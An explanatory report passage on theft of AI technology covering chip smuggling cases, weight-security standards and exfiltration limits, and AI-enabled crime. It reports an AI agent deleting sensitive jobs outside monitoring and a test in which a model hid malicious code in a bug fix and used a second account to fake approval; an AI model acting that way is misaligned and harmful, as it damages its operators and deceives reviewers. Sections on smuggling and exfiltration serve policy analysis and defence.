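Sanctions also do little to a company with no American assets, investors or suppliers, and a small reseller in China can reopen under another name. Alibaba is more exposed because its shares trade in New York and it sells cloud computing around the world. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba also ran by far the largest copying campaign, so the penalties could have the most effect on the company that copied the most.

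China could respond with restrictions of its own, and its commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering restricting exports of the country's AI, including open-weight models. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one such model could take six months. American companies could keep running the weights they had already downloaded but would lose access to new versions. Rare earths give China more leverage than AI models do, because manufacturers need continuing supplies.

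The laws would also strengthen companies that are already ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and H.R. 8283 would back those terms with the threat of federal sanctions when the competitor is foreign. Much of the evidence would come from the same companies. Supporters can reply that using false accounts and stolen cards is not fair competition, and that officials, not the companies, would decide whom to punish. One proposal would make those decisions easier to check by requiring a public summary of the evidence for every accusation. The dating errors in the agencies' September advisory are a good argument for adopting it.

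## Smuggling AI chips past export controls

American law forbids selling the best AI chips to China without a licence. Private traders evade this rule by buying the chips in the name of a customer in another country. In the largest of the recent prosecutions, the US government accuses a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer of supplying Chinese customers through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers. He denies the charges. One of his alleged accomplices has pleaded guilty, and two are fugitives.

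### What the rules forbid

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The rule also covers re-export, so a server lawfully shipped to Malaysia still needs a licence before anyone sends it on to China. The Super Micro case involves Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and the newer, more powerful B200.

The US government has relaxed its policy on some of these chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review export licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Selling an H200 to China without a licence remained illegal. Smugglers can also offer more powerful chips, and they don't report the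 buyer's identity to the US government.

Whether chips need an export licence depends on where they go, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a smuggler meant to help the Chinese state. A judge overturned the jury's espionage verdict against Linwei Ding on that question of intent.

### From purchase order to delivery

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors brought in March 2026. The three defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro who ran its business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

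Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 by prosecutors, which servers to buy. Company-1 ordered the servers as if for its own use. It and the defendants then gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, the organisation that would operate the servers.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Until the repacking, each step looked like part of an ordinary sale to a permitted country. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

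Payments passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

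Because the auditors still had to see some servers, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the machines that had already gone to China. They showed these replicas to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and prepared some again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

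Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea strongly supports the claim that a false customer concealed the shipment of servers to China. It doesn't prove what Liaw knew, which a jury will have to decide.

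### Who makes the money

Prosecutors have published the value of the servers but not the smugglers' profit. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that servers with eight B200 chips were selling in China for roughly 50% more than in the United States. At that mark-up, servers bought for $510 million would have sold for about $765 million. The $255 million difference would have had to cover Company-1, the brokers, the shipping and the dummies.

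Someone at the manufacturer can benefit from higher sales without taking any of the mark-up. Prosecutors say the purpose was to "drive sales and generate revenues".

Greg Lui, owner of the Californian computer dealer EarthMade, was arrested on 1 October 2026 and accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally carry servers for other people rather than buy them, so payments like these should make a bank or supplier ask who the real buyer is.

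### A blocked customer under another name

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the Super Micro case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They accuse him of financing servers for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and of coordinating the servers' shipment to China. Megaspeed faces no charges and has said its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Megaspeed is apparently not Company-1, since Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, and Company-1 was still buying in May 2025.

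Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that, according to the new indictment, the orders continued after the block. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it couldn't pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, but in July Liaw was allegedly urging Shao to order 256 more servers.

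A list of banned customers works only against those who buy under their own names. Forming a new company, or using an existing one in Japan, costs little compared with the value of 1,000 servers. The list is even less effective when a senior manager at the seller knows who the real buyer is and hides it from his colleagues.

### How many chips get through

The prosecutions give some idea of the scale, though they cover only schemes that investigators discovered.

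| Case | Alleged value | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | About $2.5 billion bought by Company-1; at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| EarthMade (California) | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | More than $50 million of chips seized | China and other restricted destinations | A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty; two other businessmen charged |
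| Zheng, Kelly and English (Georgia) | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |

The Texas figures come from the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, and the Georgia allegations come from its *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for CNAS that smugglers took a total of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred the number from scattered evidence, such as press investigations and sellers' offers, because smugglers hide their shipments. The estimate is good evidence that the trade is substantial, but the range is too wide to establish its exact size.

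The *Financial Times* used a narrower method, examining sales contracts and company filings and speaking to people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. The Super Micro indictment makes this figure more plausible because it attributes half that amount to one group in a few weeks of spring 2025.

Lui's alleged order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, allows a rough estimate of the number of chips involved. If the Super Micro servers cost the same and held eight chips each, as such machines commonly do, $510 million would have bought about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because servers with B200 chips cost more and prosecutors have not said that every server Company-1 bought went to China.

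Nvidia has long disputed claims of large-scale smuggling. In May 2025, the same month as some of the alleged Super Micro shipments, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company has also argued that building a data centre from smuggled chips makes little economic sense, because Nvidia won't service them. The lack of service raises the buyer's costs, but a Chinese company may accept that if it can't buy the same chips legally.

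CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* also quotes Nvidia as saying that the Georgia defendants failed to get through its checks and received no chips from it. This shows that the checks can work, but not how often they do. Nvidia has a commercial interest in showing that they work, since proof of widespread smuggling could bring stricter rules and reduce its sales.

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang told senators under oath in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the company's "customer's customer's customer". The Super Micro allegations partly support him, because they describe Nvidia selling chips to a server maker, which sold servers to Company-1, which passed them on. But Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former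 Megaspeed executive, so he is not a disinterested witness on that company. The indictment does not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme.

### What sellers have to check

American exporters may not sell goods that they know, or have reason to know, will end up somewhere forbidden. Commerce Department guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs specific to AI chips and advises sellers to check whether a customer has a data centre that can run the chips it is ordering. Company-1's false leases were allegedly meant to show that it had one.

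Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the problem and stopped shipments. Their checks allegedly failed because the people who wanted the sales could get the holds lifted and influence the choice of auditor. A better system would let compliance staff refuse an order without the sales department's consent, and would use inspectors chosen by neither the customer nor the sales department. Inspectors could also switch the servers on, which would expose non-working replicas.

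Stricter checks delay honest customers and raise their costs. A new cloud company in Malaysia may have no trading history and an unfinished data centre, which can make it look much like a front company. Sellers may respond by favouring large, established buyers, even though most small ones break no rules.

### Proving where a chip is

Location verification would let a seller check a chip's whereabouts without sending anyone to a warehouse. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since signals have a maximum speed, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

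$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would arrive at least 45 milliseconds after the server sent the number. Although a smuggler can delay a reply, they can't make it arrive any sooner, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one.

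A dummy server would fail this test because a sticker can't sign a number. The method works only if the chip is connected and its key stays secret. If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, the seller learns that it has stopped responding but not where it is. Some lawful customers also keep their machines offline for security, so a lack of response alone doesn't prove smuggling.

The Chip Security Act, which Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with its location verification. House members from both parties introduced a companion bill.

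Nvidia opposes built-in controls, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. The security objection is much stronger against a "kill switch", which can disable a chip remotely, than against a mechanism that only signs a number. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because customers may not believe that the mechanism does nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips.

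Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. The software could help an honest data-centre operator find missing machines, but a customer that plans to send its chips to China would have no reason to install it.

### Rewards and penalties

Smuggling on this scale requires many people to keep quiet. Company-1's executives, the logistics workers who repacked the servers and whoever supplied thousands of dummies could all have noticed that something was wrong. In April 2025, senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay such people for information. An informant whose tip led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of it, and the bill would protect employees from retaliation.

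A reward of $10 million on a $100 million fine could exceed what a broker pays a warehouse manager to ignore smuggling. But the government has to collect the fine first, and a front company may have no assets by the time officials reach it. The bill would therefore work best against manufacturers and large distributors. American protection from retaliation also does little for an informant in China or Malaysia. The Commerce Department would need enough staff to separate useful tips from those based on grudges or guesses.

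Congress had passed neither bill by the end of 2025, and both will lapse if they are not law by the time its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Penalties are already heavy. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the two other conspiracy charges in the Super Micro case carry up to five years each. The Commerce Department can also take away a seller's right to export, or fine it up to twice the value of a transaction without proving that it meant to break the law.

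The government has not charged Super Micro, which says "three rogue individuals" got around its controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had broken export rules before. Punishing only the individuals could leave a manufacturer with the revenue from illegal sales and little reason to strengthen its compliance department. But heavily fining a company whose own managers deceived it might discourage it from reporting what it finds.

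Penalties also have limited reach. Liaw, who lived in California, is awaiting trial, but Chang and Shao are not in custody. If Shao is in China, as American officials believe, he is unlikely to face an American court.

### What the records show about the Chinese state

In the March charges, prosecutors allege that the servers went to unnamed customers in China. In the December charges, prosecutors allege that Shao's orders served, among others, a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

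If true, these allegations connect the trade to China's military industry through a buyer and the man who financed the purchases. They don't show that the government ordered the smuggling, paid for it or received the chips. A company that sells parts to the military may also want AI chips for its commercial business. No court has yet tested the allegations, and Sun's guilty plea does not establish who used the servers.

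The claims that Megaspeed executives had links to Chinese intelligence come from outside the court case. American officials have accused Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, of such links, which China denies. Oreskovic cites a *New York Times* report, based on American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The indictment doesn't name Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing, but it refers to an unnamed owner of Megaspeed whom a source identified to Reuters as Huang.

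Prosecutors have little need to answer these questions, because sending the servers to China without a licence is a crime regardless of who uses them. Liaw's trial may therefore establish how the servers got there without revealing what they were used for.

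## Security standards written to stop non-state attackers

The attackers described so far took code, documents, training data, answers and chips, but there is no public evidence that any of them took a frontier model's weights. AI companies' security standards concentrate on preventing the theft of weights. Anthropic, for example, aims to protect its weights from criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from a state that targets it specifically. The European Union and California now require large developers to address the security of their models, but let them decide much of what that involves.

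### RAND's five security levels

RAND matched its five categories of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, limits on access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
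| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, decoys for intruders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in most of their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, integrity tests for employees |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

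At level 3, a company can rely on well-designed software to guard the weights. RAND advises against this at level 4 because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else does, so hardware must enforce the critical limits. Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

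The higher levels also interfere more with the business. At level 4 the company vets its investors and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. At level 5 an engineer may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault in a product. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

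The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND offers the levels as guidance, not a formal standard, and warns that strength in one area, such as software, doesn't make up for weakness in another, such as physical access to the data centre.

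### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. It announced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and applied them first to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction.

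The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers it covers:

- criminal hacking groups and organised cybercrime
- corporate espionage teams
- terrorist organisations, and hacktivists, who break into computers for a political cause
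- some insiders
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods

The standard leaves out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. It therefore covers a crude attack by a state but not an exceptionally sophisticated one by a criminal group.

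Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls and described a few in detail. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it called experimental. The plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also include decoys containing fake model weights, to expose intruders looking for the real ones.

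These controls would hinder some of the attackers described earlier more than others. An engineer acting alone, as Linwei Ding did when he copied files at Google, would need a colleague's approval to reach the weights. A list of approved programs is less reliable against poisoned components like those TeamPCP spread, because an approved program can load a malicious component. Anthropic claims only that the list, together with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware.

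### The change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard defines an insider's sophistication by access rather than skill. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer who has never hacked anything therefore counts as sophisticated if the job allows such requests. The standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) does not exclude them, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

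The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, and it thought jailbreaks (requests worded to get past the safeguards) were more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not affect the risk much. But one thief who published the weights would give everyone permanent use of the model without safeguards, so the small number of possible thieves is only partly reassuring.

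Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before announcing that it had met it. The timing suggests that the company was unwilling to promise protection against the employees the standard excludes. It still had some defence against them, since the approval rule applies to everyone who asks for access. The exclusion also makes it less clear when the standard covers criminal groups. A group can bribe an employee with access or take over that employee's account, and the standard doesn't make clear whether such a theft would count as the work of a criminal group, which it covers, or of a sophisticated insider, which it doesn't.

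Cloud companies raise a similar problem, because their staff can physically reach machines that run Claude. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but outsiders can't easily check how well those controls work.

### How long a data limit delays a thief

Anthropic's limit on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights. The shortest time in which a thief can copy them over the network is:

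$$t = \frac{8S}{c\,r}$$

Here *S* is the size of the model in bytes, *r* is the number of bits the thief can send out per second, and *c* is how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so sending an uncompressed copy at 10 billion bits per second takes 800 seconds.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy | Copy reduced to a quarter of the size |
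|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy usually performs somewhat worse than the original.

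The company can't set the limit below what it needs to answer customers. If its servers produce a million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the text alone needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy the model in about three days, but customers would stop getting answers. Using a tenth of it would take about 29 days and attract less attention.

Experts consulted by RAND disagreed sharply about limits on how fast data can leave. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The type of traffic probably matters a great deal. Text needs little capacity, but video and moving a new model between data centres need much more. The number of servers that can send data out matters too, since a thief who controls ten servers with separate limits can copy the model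 ten times as fast as with one.

A delay also helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. Google discovered Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them, and a thief who went unnoticed for that long could still have stolen a model despite the 93-day limit. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device.

### What the companies promise now

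Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and in the version that took effect on 8 July it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its safety measures, less careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

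In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to broadly strengthen its security by 1 July 2027. Models for which Anthropic itself recommends SL4 could therefore arrive before it finishes that work. Anthropic also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

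Anthropic has made some progress towards the isolation that RAND recommends. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put little work into physical security to match. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists other projects that the company considered but did not select in its first round. One would have continuously vetted staff in high-risk jobs, and another would have let staff use models only through an API, without access to the weights. Both would have addressed the insiders whom ASL-3 does not cover.

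Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new public reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. According to a security commentary from ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights in August and withheld caveats on six without identifying which. Anthropic also acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days.

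One incident in the same report shows how an insider might escape notice. An AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted many jobs on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agent, so the company found out from the damage. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the deletion, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of such computers.

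Google DeepMind ties its commitments more directly to RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google DeepMind's target for dangerous biological abilities is lower than Anthropic's, since RAND did not design SL2 to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

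OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not use RAND's levels. It requires security controls for models with "High" capability, including access management and outside audits. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Some of the protection at all three companies therefore depends on what their competitors do.

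### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both deal with the theft of weights, but they work differently.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Published 10 July 2025; the underlying legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement a year later | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
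| Companies | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Attackers | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the company expects | "Internal or external parties" |
| Main duty | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it | Publish and follow a framework describing how the company secures unreleased weights |
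| Reporting a theft of weights | To the EU's AI Office within five days, for a serious breach | To a state office within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of such a model to give it adequate cybersecurity. Following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories must expect attacks from at least non-state attackers and insiders, and they decide whether to expect attacks from states too, taking into account what their models can do. They must adopt a list of specific protections or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

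The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are freely available. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. Under this exemption, every strong open-weight release could remove the duty to protect some older closed models.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but sets no minimum level of security. A company that doesn't follow its stated practices risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes once-voluntary promises legally enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. The reporting duty is also narrow, since a company would not have to report under this rule that a criminal group had copied its model and quietly sold it unless someone was hurt.

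### The public record of leaked weights

Both leaks that RAND mentions began with people who had received a copy legitimately. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the online forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

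Mensch described the leaked file as a compressed version of an old model. This may be why RAND counts only one certain case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Neither leak required hacking, and neither seems to have been an attempt to make money. Both leaks support RAND's advice to keep the weights in a few guarded places, because a company can't control how well other organisations protect the copies it sends them.

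Between then and early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights was publicly confirmed. Anthropic has disclosed that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers misused an API key to reach several models, including Mythos Preview, but says nobody took weights. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

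The lack of a known theft is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen model weights than that states haven't. A criminal group would probably try to sell the weights, threaten to publish them or boast about the theft, as sellers did with Mistral's code. An intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### Criminals with AI agents

These standards assume that most criminal groups will stay much less capable than states, but AI agents can reduce the people, time and money that an attack needs. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic argues that AI's danger goes well beyond finding new flaws because attackers can use it to work faster at every stage, against more targets and with fewer resources. The suspected criminal whom Google saw using agents to collect credentials fits this pattern.

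Amazon reported another example in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills and a financial motive used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was well defended. AI greatly increased the number of victims, but ordinary precautions still worked.

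More capable models may also supply attackers with skill. According to ai.rud.is, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The agent had picked the wrong target, and the institute had removed the model's normal safeguards, but the model still attempted the kind of supply-chain attack that TeamPCP carried out.

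Criminals can't ordinarily buy Mythos 5 in that condition. But they can download an open-weight model, remove its tendency to refuse, and run it where no AI company can watch them or close their account. NIST rated one of Zhipu's models the best open-weight model at hacking, and ai.rud.is says Zhipu's GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, though it gives no test results. How far open models lag behind the best closed models determines how long defenders have to fix the flaws that the closed models can find.

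AI is likely to narrow the gap between criminals and states most in hacking, where software can do much of the work, and least in attacks that depend on physical access or legal power. It doesn't give criminals a state's legal cover, power to intercept communications or ability to get a tampered chip into a server before delivery. Defenders can also use AI, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview.

Criminals may also have more reason to steal weights in future. Anthropic expects its stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make theft more attractive by comparison, because they make it harder to use its models without safeguards by other means. It also thinks models are improving faster than companies' defences.

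This would make it harder to justify ASL-3's exclusion of about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups. If AI helps many more groups find zero-days and build new attacks from them, Anthropic could keep meeting the standard while being protected against fewer and fewer of the criminals it was meant to stop. To keep those criminals out, the company would have to adopt some of the measures that RAND reserved for defending against states.

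## How non-state threats differ from state threats, and which policies fit

States and profit-seeking thieves often break in by the same methods, but they want different things and fear different consequences. A criminal group has to find someone who will pay. A rival firm has customers and assets it could lose in court. An intelligence service doesn't need to sell what it takes, and its officers rarely face a foreign court. Policies that cut a thief's profits or threaten punishment therefore work mainly on companies and criminals, while defence against a state depends more on making the theft difficult. Private hackers who sell to governments are harder to classify.

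### Espionage at F5 and the BRICKSTORM campaign

The Seattle company F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic on large organisations' networks. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered intruders in the systems its engineers use to develop BIG-IP. It blamed a nation-state and said the intruders had gained "long-term, persistent access", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). The intruders had copied parts of the source code and details of security flaws that F5 was still working on. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, links the intrusion to a China-based espionage group and says the intruders also took some customers' configuration data.

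Details of unfixed flaws are valuable to attackers because F5's customers can't yet protect themselves. A criminal group would have had good reason to use or sell them quickly, but F5 found no sign that anyone had used the key flaws, according to Reuters (2025). Investigators also found no sign that the intruders had altered F5's code or reached its financial records. The intruders seem to have wanted material for breaking into other organisations later, though F5 may have discovered them before they could use it.

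CyberScoop reported that F5 announced the breach only on 15 October because the US Justice Department had allowed it to wait. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's head of security acknowledged that the company's controls had been "uneven". Even a highly skilled state attacker may not need its best methods if the target has a weak spot.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer campaign against American law firms, software providers and other businesses. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will. The attackers install it on devices such as routers, where ordinary security software can't run. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, Mandiant, 2026). Many companies keep their network records for only 90 days, so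 by the time these victims looked for the original break-in, they had already deleted the evidence.

AI companies hold source code and reports of flaws similar to those held by F5, which does not build frontier models. Chinese government-backed groups have allegedly targeted AI companies too, according to *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026). In July 2026 one group impersonated a former White House official and invited AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to join a fake "AI Policy Advisory Committee". It then tried to steal the login details of those who replied. A criminal would struggle to sell an expert's private views on export controls, but a government could use them in trade negotiations.

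### Comparing states, companies and criminals

| | Intelligence service | Rival company | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Military, economic or political advantage | Catching up for less than research would cost | Money, sometimes attention |
| Usual target | Source code, unfixed flaws, private communications | Training methods, models' answers and reasoning | Keys, customer records, anything a victim would pay to keep private |
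| Patience | Months or years | As long as the source stays useful | Often hours or days |
| Secrecy | Hides the theft indefinitely | Hides it to avoid lawsuits and bans | Hides until it demands money |
| What happens to the stolen material | Keeps it or uses it in later operations | Uses it to build products | Sells it, publishes it or holds it for ransom |
| Courts and markets | Little exposure to either | Can lose lawsuits, customers, investors and suppliers | Depends on whether the thief lives where police will act |

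Criminals carry out most of the attacks that technology companies notice. CrowdStrike (2026) found that financially motivated attackers accounted for 65% of hands-on-keyboard operations against the technology sector in the year to the end of March 2026. In these operations, a person works inside the victim's systems instead of leaving the work to malware. Over the same period, extortion groups named 572 technology organisations on their leak sites, and brokers advertised access to 277. CrowdStrike sees only detected intrusions, so its figures probably understate the share carried out by careful spies.

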